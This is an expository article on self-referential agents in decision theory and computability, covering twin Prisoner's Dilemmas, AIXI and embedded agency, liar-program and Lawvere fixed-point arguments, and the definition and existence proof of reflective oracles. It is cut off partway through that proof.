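# Self-Referential Agents: Defining Agents That Predict or Contain Copies of Themselves

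## What it means for an agent to model itself

A self-referential agent is one whose model of the world includes itself, copies of itself, or other agents that predict it. The subject lies between decision theory, game theory and the theory of computation. Standard accounts of rational choice describe an agent that is separate from its situation, predicts the result of each available action, and takes the action with the best result. When the agent is part of the situation, predicting what will happen includes predicting its own choice, which it has not yet made.

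Suppose a computer program must either cooperate or defect, and an identical program on another machine faces the same choice at the same moment. Each program has a full copy of the other's source code. The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the first player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
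| First player defects | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If two programs each start by running the other to see what it does, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither reaches a decision. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) observe in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that simulation works against opponents whose programs halt but breaks down once all the players attempt it.

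There is a shortcut in this case because identical programs in identical positions produce the same output. The only possible results are 2/3 each and 1/3 each, so cooperation looks better. Philosophers call this example the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses it to separate two views of rationality. Classical game theory recommends defection even against an exact copy, while an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice will cooperate. Both views assume an agent that can hold a consistent model of itself and its copy, and it is not obvious that such an agent can exist.

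### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

The classical argument for defection holds the other player's behaviour fixed. In game theory, a strategy is a rule for choosing actions, and a mixed strategy chooses among them at random with set probabilities. A best response is a strategy that earns at least as much on average as any alternative, given what the other players do. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 2q/3 on average and defecting earns q + (1 − q)/3, which is 1/3 more for every value of q. Defection is therefore the only best response to anything the other player might do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect.

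Matching Pennies works differently. Each player picks heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices agree, and the second wins if they differ:

| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First player: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium here, because the losing player would rather switch. Wyeth and colleagues point to a comic version in William Goldman's *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks. The game does have an equilibrium if the players can randomize. If the second player shows heads with probability q, the first player earns q on average from heads and 1 − q from tails, so is indifferent exactly when q is 1/2. The same calculation holds with the roles reversed. In the only equilibrium,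 both players toss fair coins and each earns 1/2 on average.

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. That does not yet help a program trying to make sense of its surroundings. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced a way around this problem in *Reflective Oracles*, using a device that answers some questions at random. They object that classical game theory starts from an explicit list of players, whereas real players are physical things, no more special than rocks or clouds. A theory that treats opponents as ordinary parts of the world has to start from an agent's model of the world.

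### Histories, policies and environments

Theories of agents that model themselves are usually set in general reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept from its environment, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. A history is the finite, ordered record of the agent's past actions and percepts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and outgoing data packets and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-step history might record that the agent cooperated, saw the other player cooperate and earned 2/3, then cooperated again, saw the other player defect and earned 0.

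A policy, which game theorists would call a strategy, is a rule giving the probability of each next action after every history. For example, "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever" is a policy known as grim trigger. An environment is a rule giving the probability of each next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. For each player, the opponent is part of the environment. For example, an opponent who copies the player's previous move, together with the payoff table, forms an environment in which cooperating now raises the reward available in the next round.

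A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. If the agent cooperates at the first step with probability 1/2 and its opponent cooperates with probability 3/4, the one-step history in which both cooperate has probability 3/8. Meulemans and colleagues call a single probability distribution over whole histories, covering both the agent's actions and its percepts, a universe.

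The agent tries to collect reward, but an endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so the theory discounts later ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, multiplying their discounted sum by 1 − γ keeps the total in that range. The choice of γ can change which policy is best. Against a grim trigger, cooperating forever has a value of 2/3. Defecting at once earns 1 in the first round and 1/3 in every later round, for a value of (1 − γ) + γ/3, or 1 − 2γ/3. Cooperating is therefore better whenever γ is greater than 1/2.

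An agent rarely knows its environment, so a Bayesian agent starts with a list of candidates and a prior weight for each. It predicts with their mixture, the weighted average of what the candidates predict. Say the list holds two opponents, one that always cooperates and one that tosses a fair coin each round, with weight 1/2 each. The mixture then gives cooperation a probability of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2, which is 3/4. If the opponent does cooperate, Bayes' rule raises the first candidate's weight to 2/3, and the prediction for the next round rises to 5/6. A single defection would reduce that weight to zero. In symbols, writing h for the history, a for the latest action, e for the next percept and w(ν | h) for the current weight of candidate ν, the mixture is

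ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a), summed over all candidates ν.

A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under this mixture. A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that if the true environment is on the list with positive weight, then with probability one the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history the agent actually experiences. The true environment must be on the list, but it need not be stationary, so it may contain opponents who are themselves learning.

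### AIXI and the agents it leaves out

Ray Solomonoff proposed, in effect, listing every candidate that a program can generate. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general test can identify them all. For example, a program might print 1 with probability 1/2, print 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise loop forever, so the probabilities of its next symbol add up to only 3/4. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities to sequences that allows such gaps. The probability of a sequence x must be at least the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions, whereas an ordinary distribution requires the two to be equal.

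Solomonoff induction is a mixture over all the semimeasures that programs can generate in this way, with greater weight on simpler ones. A candidate whose shortest description is K bits long gets weight 2⁻ᴷ, so a 10-bit candidate starts with a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit candidate with about one in a million. The bound on total prediction error grows roughly in proportion to the true candidate's K, so the mixture converges fastest when the truth is simple.

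In 2000 Marcus Hutter added planning to this method and called the resulting agent AIXI. It is a short definition of ideal behaviour for an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment. AIXI keeps a Solomonoff-style mixture over environments. For each possible action, it averages over the percepts that might follow, assuming that it will choose its later actions in the same optimal way. It then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

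AIXI also falls outside the class of environments it considers. Its list consists of exactly the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The mixture is one of these, so it belongs to its own list, but planning with the mixture is harder to compute. To pick the better of two actions, AIXI must compare two values that it can only approximate, and when the values are equal or nearly so, no particular amount of approximation is sure to settle which is larger. Leike proved that no computable sequence of guesses converges to AIXI's choices. Such a sequence does exist for an agent that settles for almost the best value, but Meulemans and colleagues note that even this weaker agent is too hard to compute to appear on AIXI's list. An environment that contains another AIXI is therefore missing from the list, and the convergence guarantee no longer applies to it.

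Adding the missing environments to the list does not work, because an agent that plans against a longer list is a new agent, and the longer list may not include it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) describe this as typical in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

AIXI is the standard example of a dualistic agent, which is modelled as being outside its environment and exchanging only actions and percepts with it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. The assumption that the agent is outside its environment is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but it fails for a robot, whose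 processor sits in the same room as the objects it moves.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts an agent outside its environment with one that is part of it. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold every possible game in his head, treats the game as a function from button presses to pictures, and never needs to think about himself. Emmy plays real life, and she is part of what she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is itself a fact about her environment, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. An embedded agent like Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, is made of the same sort of parts, and can reason about and alter itself. An environment much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot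 should decide as though it were also controlling a second robot that runs the same code and has had the same experiences.

No single construction captures all of this. Fallenstein and colleagues keep the perfect Bayesian reasoner, with unlimited computing power, as a first approximation, and so set aside the fact that Emmy is smaller than her world. They try instead to remove the difference in kind between the agent and the things it reasons about. They work at this level because self-reference causes trouble even for agents with unlimited time and memory.

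### A program can have its own source code

Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that a program can use its own complete text without having to contain an endless series of copies within copies. His second recursion theorem guarantees that, for any computable procedure Q that accepts a program text and some further data y, there is a program p that does on input y exactly what Q does on inputs p and y. A programmer may therefore write code as if one of its variables already held the text of the finished program.

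An instruction in English shows the trick:

> Print the next phrase, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the next phrase, then print it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who carries out the instruction prints an exact copy of it. The instruction contains a quotation of only its first half, but using that quotation twice, once bare and once in quotation marks, rebuilds the whole. Programmers call a program that prints its own text this way a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A program can also pass the rebuilt text to another of its routines for analysis instead of printing it. The same method yields two programs that each have the other's source code, as Fallenstein and colleagues point out, so the twin programs in the opening example are possible.

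A program can have its own source code without knowing what it will do. If its first step is to run that code to the end, the simulated copy must start with the same step, and so on, so the program never finishes, however fast the machine. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who saw the same limit in games between machines. He observed that a universal machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while taking part in the game. The twins avoided this problem by noticing that their source code was identical, which told them that their outputs would agree but not what those outputs would be. No method of analysing source code can let every program predict its own output, because a program that obtained a correct forecast could then output something else.

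## Why exact self-prediction leads to contradiction

A program that has its own source code can fail to predict itself in two ways. It may run forever without reaching a prediction (a regress), or it may reach a prediction and then act contrary to it (a contradiction). A better method of analysis sometimes ends a regress, as it did for the identical twins, but no method removes a contradiction. Both failures occur in Matching Pennies when the players are deterministic programs that know each other's code.

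### Two programs that simulate each other

In Matching Pennies, the first player wants the choices to agree and the second wants them to differ. Suppose both players are programs. The first runs the second and copies its choice, while the second runs the first and makes the opposite choice. Each simulation starts another before it can finish, so the unfinished simulations keep accumulating and neither program ever makes a choice.

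Neither program makes a prediction, so neither makes a false one. The regress occurs only when each program simulates the other. If the second program instead ignores its opponent and uses the millionth binary digit of π as its choice, the first program's simulation halts and the first player wins.

A depth limit also stops the regress. Let a program with limit n simulate its opponent with limit n − 1, and let a program with limit 0 show heads. Every run now halts. When both players have the same limit, the results are:

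| Limit | First player | Second player | Wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | tails | first player's |
| 2 | tails | tails | second player's |
| 3 | tails | heads | first player's |
| 4 | heads | heads | second player's |

The first player's forecast is right exactly when the two choices match, and the second player's is right exactly when they differ, so one forecast must be wrong no matter how many levels of simulation the players run.

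A predictor must also be fast, because a forecast is useful only if it arrives before the event. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* considers a universal computer that predicts its own runs, always reaching the result in fewer steps than the run takes. For the fastest run that produces a given output, the predictor would have to produce that output in even fewer steps, which is impossible. A universal predictor is therefore too slow to forecast some of its own quickest actions.

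### A program that does the opposite

Now suppose that both players have perfect predictors of any kind. Let a be the first player's choice and b the second's, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The first player correctly predicts the second's choice and matches it, so a = b. The second player correctly predicts the first's choice and does the opposite, so b = 1 − a. Together these give a = 1 − a, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. Fallenstein and colleagues trace the conflict to the assumption that a player can work out its opponent's choice from the opponent's source code.

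A single program can produce the same conflict. The liar program, named after the sentence "This sentence is false", obtains its own code, gets a predictor's forecast of that code's output, and outputs the opposite, so any definite forecast is wrong. Matching Pennies splits the liar program between two players, one who copies the other's predicted move and one who reverses it. If both players wanted to match, the equations would be a = b and b = a, which have two solutions. Perfect prediction would then be consistent but would not determine what the players do.

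Fallenstein and colleagues quote Binmore's remark about machines that cannot both predict and play. The remark concerns programs that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before the game. A spectator could read both descriptions, run the programs and, if they halt, write down the correct result. The contradiction arises only if a player can read that result before choosing. Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is in this sense an unattainable ideal.

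Real computers never reach the contradiction, because no program is a perfect predictor. A universal simulator can run any program, but it gives no answer when the simulated program runs forever. A liar program that uses such a simulator to predict itself simulates itself simulating itself without end, so it never gets a prediction to reverse.

Alan Turing's halting problem shows that some of these missing answers are unavoidable. Suppose a program H always correctly reports whether program n halts on input m. Then someone could write a program D that, on input n, halts if H reports that n does not halt on its own text, and loops forever otherwise. Given its own text, D halts if H reports that it does not halt and loops if H reports that it does, so H is wrong either way. The contradiction comes from requiring H to answer every time. Higuchi (2025) stresses in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point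 Theorem* that the universal simulator does not cause it.

### A halting oracle moves the problem up a level

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions that no program may be able to answer. A halting oracle reports whether any given ordinary program halts. A player with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary opponent by asking whether the opponent's program halts and, if it does, running it to the end. This player always wins Matching Pennies against such opponents.

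The advantage disappears when both players have the halting oracle, because each opponent is then a program that calls the oracle, and the oracle answers questions only about programs without oracle calls. As Fallenstein and colleagues point out, a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another such machine.

A stronger oracle, called the Turing jump of the first, could report which of these oracle-using programs halt. A player with the stronger oracle beats every player with the weaker one, but two players with the stronger oracle still cannot predict each other. Repeating the jump never solves this, because a liar program can ask its own oracle whether it will halt and then do the opposite. The agents that most need to predict one another, such as an agent and its copies, are always evenly matched, so they face this problem at every level.

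### The same argument against a learner

A learner can predict an agent without reading its source code by watching its past choices, giving each possible next choice a probability, and improving with experience. A version of the liar argument still applies. If a predictor just guesses the next bit, a second program can compute each guess and output the other bit, making every guess wrong. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* reports that every computable predictor has a computable sequence that it cannot predict at all, and that letting the predictor give probabilities does not fundamentally avoid the problem.

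If the predictor gives probabilities, the opposing program outputs a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 1/2. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents this as a short form of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam wanted to show that no computable method of prediction can eventually detect every computable pattern.

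The short form has a gap. An estimable predictor is one whose probabilities a program can compute to any precision requested in advance, but no finite precision reveals whether a probability is exactly 1/2 or very slightly more. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives a version that never has to find out:

1. Compute the predictor's probability for 1 to within 1/8.
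2. If the result is at most 1/2, output 1. The true probability of 1 is then at most 5/8.
3. Otherwise output 0. The true probability of 1 is then more than 3/8, so the probability of 0 is less than 5/8.
4. Repeat for the next bit.

The predictor gives every bit in the sequence a probability of at most 5/8. Writing ρ for the predictor, the probability of the first H bits satisfies

ρ(x₁x₂…x_H) ≤ (5/8)ᴴ.

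The bound is below 1 in 100 after 10 bits and about 4 × 10⁻²¹ after 100 bits. Yet the sequence is computable, because a short program can generate it from the predictor's code.

The resulting sequence may be very simple. For example, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1 after k ones in n bits. This probability starts at 1/2, so the opposing program outputs 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the program outputs 0, and the probability returns to 1/2. The sequence is therefore 1, 0, 1, 0, repeating forever. Laplace's rule gives the first ten bits a probability of 1 in 2,772, while a predictor of this alternating pattern would give them a probability of 1.

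Adding the alternating pattern as a second hypothesis with equal weight gives a new predictor, which has its own opposing sequence. That sequence starts with 0, which immediately rules out the added hypothesis, and continues 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Any further change that leaves the predictor estimable also leaves it with an opposing sequence.

The standard term for what such a predictor lacks is dominance. One distribution ρ dominates another, ν, if there is a fixed positive number c such that ρ(x) ≥ c · ν(x) for every finite sequence x. (A dominant strategy in game theory is something else.) A mixture that gives ν a weight of w dominates it with c = w. Sterkenburg shows that the mixture's total penalty therefore never exceeds ν's by more than log(1/w), on any sequence of any length, if the penalty for each prediction is the logarithm of one over the probability given to the actual outcome.

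Let ν be the hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to the opposing sequence. Dominance would require ρ(x₁…x_H) to stay above the positive constant c for every H, but it is at most (5/8)ᴴ, which tends to 0 as H grows. Therefore, no estimable predictor dominates all computable hypotheses, even when those hypotheses are restricted to deterministic ones. The predictor's excess penalty grows by at least log₂(8/5) ≈ 0.68 bits per step.

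An opponent can do this in repeated Matching Pennies. If the first player estimates the second player's next move to within 1/8 and shows whichever side seems more likely, the second player can run the same calculation and show the other side. The first player then loses every round to an opponent whose behaviour is entirely computable.

Suwandi also compares a fixed estimable predictor with a mixture that gives positive weight to every computable sequence. If the opposing sequence has weight w in the mixture, then over H steps, on sequences drawn from the mixture, the predictor's average penalty exceeds the mixture's by at least wH log₂(8/5) − 1 bits. The gap eventually grows without limit, though perhaps slowly. For a weight of 1/1,000, the bound becomes positive only after about 1,475 steps. The result does not rule out predictors built for a known number of steps or for a restricted class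 of environments.

The difficulty arises even for primitive recursive programs, which use only loops whose length is fixed before they start. These programs therefore always halt, and a program can list them all. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) studies a predictor that competes with every primitive recursive predictor, and proves that such a predictor cannot itself be primitive recursive.

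Solomonoff's mixture comes closer to covering itself, since it belongs to its own list of semimeasures. But each prediction is a ratio of two of its probabilities, and lower bounds on both do not give a lower bound on the ratio. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate the predictions from below. If one could, another program could use it to print 1s until the lower bound on the probability of another 1 passed 1/2, print a 0, and start again. The bound would always pass 1/2 eventually, because the mixture's predictions converge to the correct ones on any computable sequence, including one that continues with 1s forever. The resulting sequence is also computable, so the predictions should converge on it too, but the mixture would assign a probability above 1/2 to a 1 each time the next symbol was a 0.

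Solomonoff's predictions are still limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to them, but without any indication of how close the latest guess is. Sterkenburg observes that a forecaster who has to act must stop refining at some point and use the current guess. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can decide, the predictor can't be used in practice.

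A halting oracle makes Solomonoff's predictions estimable, but it also lets programs generate new sequences. The opposing program needs only the predictor's probabilities, so if the predictor uses an oracle, a program with the same oracle can build a sequence that defeats it. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, generalizes this to any deterministic oracle. The best mixture over the semimeasures that programs with the oracle can approximate from below makes predictions that those programs cannot estimate. The oracle's Turing jump makes these predictions estimable but also enlarges the class of semimeasures, and programs with the jump cannot estimate the predictions of the best mixture over the larger class.

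The argument works only if the opposing program generates one definite sequence. A deterministic oracle ensures this because it always gives the same answer to the same question. If the oracle sometimes answers at random, the program may produce random bits instead. When those bits are like fair coin flips, a predictor that gives each value a probability of 1/2 is correct, so there is no contradiction.

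### Lawvere's fixed-point theorem

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere found that all these arguments use the same calculation. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates it using only sets and functions, and uses it to derive the liar paradox, Turing's halting problem and Georg Cantor's proof that every set has more subsets than members.

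Garrabrant (2017), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, applies the theorem to agents that observe one another. Each agent sees one other agent and then acts. Let E(a, x) be what agent a does on meeting agent x. With three agents and two actions, a table of E might look like this:

| | Meets A | Meets B | Meets C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

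The diagonal entries, 0, 1, 0, are the agents' responses to copies of themselves. Reversing them gives 1, 0, 1, which is the rule "do the opposite of what the other agent does when it meets its own copy". No agent in the table follows this rule. Adding an agent D that responds to the first three this way does not complete the table, because D also has a response to its own copy, which extends the diagonal, and no agent in the larger table follows the reverse of that longer diagonal.

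By Lawvere's theorem, if every possible rule appears as some agent's row, then every function g from the set of actions to itself has a fixed point, an action y with g(y) = y. The proof uses the rule h(x) = g(E(x, x)). By assumption, some agent a follows this rule, so E(a, x) = h(x) for every x. Setting x = a gives E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g. Negation on {0, 1} has no fixed point because it swaps the two values, so no table of two-valued responses can contain every possible rule. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) extends this kind of argument to players who hold beliefs about one another.

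Adding more actions does not help by itself. Higuchi points out that any set with at least two members has a function to itself with no fixed point, so a table can contain every possible rule only if there is just one action. With more actions, a table can be complete only for a restricted set of rules. Yanofsky makes the same point in words. If "meaningless" becomes a third value alongside true and false, the paradox returns with a sentence that calls itself "false or meaningless".

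Ordinary programming accepts one such restriction, and as a result some questions never receive an answer. If "never halts" counts as a third result besides yes and no, a program that reverses another program's output leaves this result unchanged, because it waits forever for an output to reverse. Negation then has a fixed point, which is the endless regress. The same reasoning yields Kleene's recursion theorem.

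The rules can also be restricted to continuous ones, in which small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Higuchi gives an example in which the agents are sets of numbers, and each number encodes an instruction such as "output 4 whatever the input" or "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". The table is complete for the class of rules in which each output depends on a finite part of the input and adding input never removes an output, and this class excludes negation.

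If agents can randomize, we can replace the actions 0 and 1 with a probability between 0 and 1. Every continuous function g from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, because g(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it must equal 0 for some p in [0, 1]. Negation becomes g(p) = 1 − p, which has a fixed point at 1/2. Continuous functions on other spaces may have no fixed point. For example, rotating a circle by a quarter turn moves every point on it. Garrabrant asks whether some space of agents can contain, for every continuous rule, an agent that follows it. Lawvere's theorem rules this out if the responses are points on a circle, but not if they are probabilities.

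So we should give up the assumption that every answer must be definite. If a perfect predictor may answer with a probability of 1/2 when asked about a liar program, it can always answer, and programs can use its answers.

An agent limited to continuous rules cannot play Matching Pennies well. As a comment on Garrabrant's post notes, good play is discontinuous, because the first player should show heads if the second player's probability of heads is even slightly above 1/2, and tails if it is slightly below. At exactly 1/2, the player is indifferent, and this is the only point where an oracle needs to be free to answer at random.

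## Reflective oracles: the definition and why they exist

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues define it for probabilistic oracle machines, which are programs that can flip coins and put questions to an oracle. A query consists of such a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, called the threshold. It asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Suppose for now that M halts with probability one and always outputs 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it follows this rule on every such query:

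- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, at random with any fixed probability.

The probability that M outputs 1 depends on M's coin flips and on any randomness in the answers M receives. The oracle's answers must therefore be correct about programs whose behaviour depends on those answers, so the rule is a condition on the oracle as a whole. The rule does not give a method for finding the answers, and it is not obvious that any oracle can satisfy it.

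Calls to the oracle are independent, like tosses of a coin, even when a program repeats the same query. A table that lists the probability of the answer 1 for every query therefore describes an oracle completely.

### Programs that ask about themselves

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own code in a query. The liar program can therefore ask the oracle about itself with threshold 0.5 and output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 0.5, the rule would require the oracle to answer 1 every time. Then x would be 1 and 1 − x would be 0, which is a contradiction. Assuming that 1 − x is below 0.5 leads to a similar contradiction. So 1 − x must be 0.5, and every reflective oracle answers this query with 0 or 1 with equal probability.

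The coin's bias depends on the threshold. If the liar queries the oracle about itself with threshold 0.3, the same argument forces 1 − x = 0.3, so the oracle must return 1 with probability 0.7, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

When a program asks the oracle the same question twice, the oracle's answer probabilities depend on whether the two answers are independent. Suppose a program asks twice about its own output with threshold 0.25, and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, independently each time, the program outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)². The oracle's rule requires this to equal 0.25, so x = 0.5. If the second answer always repeated the first, the program would output 1 with probability 1 − x, and x would have to be 0.75. With threshold 0.3, the independent version gives x = 1 − √0.3, or about 0.452, so an oracle's answer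 probabilities can be irrational even though every threshold is rational.

The truth-teller asks about itself with threshold 0.5 and outputs the answer unchanged. It outputs 1 with probability x, and several values of x are consistent:

| Oracle answers 1 with probability | Program outputs 1 with probability | Answer the rule requires | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | no |
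| 0.5 | 0.5 | either | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Each consistent value for the truth-teller's query belongs to some reflective oracle. The existence theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues lets us fix the answers to any set of queries in advance and still find an oracle that follows the rule on all the others. If we fix the answer to the truth-teller's query at 0, 0.5 or 1, the resulting oracle follows the rule there too. We can also choose among these values separately for each of the infinitely many versions of the truth-teller that differ only in unused lines of code, so the definition allows infinitely many reflective oracles.

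### Why no program can test for equality

A program can use the oracle to estimate another program's output probability by binary search. The first query checks whether the probability is above 1/2, and the second checks 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer. Each query halves the range of possible values, so ten queries narrow it to a width of less than 0.001.

The contradiction would return if a program could always determine whether a probability was exactly 0.5. Suppose a program applies this test to itself, outputs 1 if its probability of outputting 1 is exactly 0.5, and otherwise behaves like the liar with threshold 0.5. If its probability were exactly 0.5, it would always output 1, so its probability would be 1. If its probability were anything else, it would behave like the liar, whose probability has to be 0.5. Therefore, no program with a reflective oracle can perform the test.

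Binary search shows where an attempt at the test fails. Suppose the true probability is 0.5. The first question is then a tie, and the oracle may answer at random. If it answers 1, the search continues between 0.5 and 1, and the oracle answers 0 to every later question, so the range shrinks towards 0.5 from above. If it first answers 0, the range shrinks towards 0.5 from below. The estimate is correct either way, but at every stage there are slightly different numbers that the program can't distinguish from 0.5. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the liar argument fails because the program can't determine the probability exactly.

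Repeating a query can sometimes reveal a tie, where the output probability equals the threshold, because the oracle's answers can differ only in that case. A program could try to exploit this by asking about itself n times with threshold 0.5 and outputting 0 only if all n answers are 1. If each answer is 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − xⁿ. The oracle's rule forces this to equal 0.5, so x is the nth root of 1/2, which is 0.5 for one query, about 0.933 for ten and about 0.993 for a hundred. For any n, all the answers are 1 in half of the program's runs, and in those runs they give no evidence of the tie.

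### Programs that may never halt

Fallenstein and colleagues extend the rule to programs that have a positive probability of running forever. The oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, outputs 0 with probability 1/4 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.75. Between these values, the rule allows any answer. If we divided the missing 1/4 between the two outputs, the program's probability of outputting 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.75. A reflective oracle makes this division, which is called completion, so that the probabilities add up to one.

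Wyeth and colleagues use a strict definition, under which each program has a single cutoff q. The oracle answers 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above it, and it may randomize only at q. They call such an oracle a step reflective oracle. In the example, q may be any number from 0.5 to 0.75, and the completed program outputs 1 with probability q.

Leike and colleagues use a looser definition that lets the oracle randomize in any way throughout the range from 0.5 to 0.75. A binary search can then end at different numbers on different runs, so they take the average result. If the oracle tosses a fair coin for every threshold in this range, the search ends at 0.5 with probability 1/2, at 0.75 with probability 1/4, and otherwise at a number drawn uniformly between the two. The average is 19/32, or about 0.594, which becomes the completed probability of outputting 1.

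The two definitions agree on programs that halt with probability one, because the free range is then a single point. Wyeth and colleagues trace the strict version to Fallenstein and colleagues. The extended rule does not require a single cutoff for each program, but the original existence proof produces one.

A program can also produce outputs with exactly the completed probability and halt with probability one. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 one binary digit at a time, while a binary search narrows down the completed probability of outputting 1. It outputs 1 once the random number is certainly below that probability and 0 once it is certainly above. Each round has an even chance of finishing, so the procedure averages two rounds. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this kind of search uses only the original program's description and never runs it, so there is no delay even if the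 original program would loop forever.

The choice of oracle determines the completion. A program that loops forever on every input has no output probabilities for the oracle to match, so its cutoff for each input can be any number from 0 to 1. By setting each cutoff to 0 or 1, an oracle can store any infinite sequence of bits in the completions of one looping program. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over sequences is therefore computable with some reflective oracle.

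Agents usually have more than two possible actions and percepts, so Wyeth and colleagues extend the strict definition to programs that output one of several symbols. A query then also names a symbol, and each symbol has its own cutoff. The cutoffs must add up to one, and each must be at least as large as the program's actual probability of outputting that symbol. Suppose a program outputs a with probability 1/2 and b with probability 1/4, never outputs c, and otherwise runs forever. The missing 1/4 could raise any one of the cutoffs, to 3/4 for a, 1/2 for b or 1/4 for c. If each cutoff were set separately, all three could be raised this way, and they would add up to 3/2.

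Wyeth and colleagues also give symbols types, so that a program meant to choose an action receives a completion over actions only. If the program outputs a percept instead, the oracle treats it as if it had not halted. They add that the looser definition is hard to extend directly to larger alphabets.

### The existence proof

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist by showing that some oracle and some set of forecasts agree with each other. They use a fixed-point theorem for maps that send each point to a set of points.

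Each point of the space is a pair of tables. The answer table gives, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The forecast table gives, for each program, a proposed probability that it outputs 1. The tables may contain any numbers between 0 and 1, and most pairs are inconsistent.

There are countably many programs and rational thresholds, so each pair amounts to an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. The space of such lists is convex, which means that a weighted average of any two lists is also in the space. It is also compact, which here means that every sequence of lists has a subsequence in which every entry converges.

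The map takes a pair of tables to the set of all updated pairs that meet certain conditions. For a query about M with threshold p, the new answer probability is 1 if the old forecast for M is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any value from 0 to 1 if they are equal.

The new forecast for M looks one computation step ahead. Fallenstein and colleagues treat a program's memory contents as part of the program, so whatever remains to run after one step is another program with its own entry in the table. The new forecast depends on M's first step:

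| First step of M | New forecast for M |
|---|---|
| Halts with output 1 | 1 |
| Halts with output 0 | 0 |
| Halts with any other output | any number from 0 to 1 |
| Ordinary step, leaving program N | old forecast for N |
| Coin flip, leaving N with probability r and N′ otherwise | r × old forecast for N + (1 − r) × old forecast for N′ |
| Oracle call, leaving N after the answer 1 and N′ after the answer 0 | the same average, with r taken from the old answer table |

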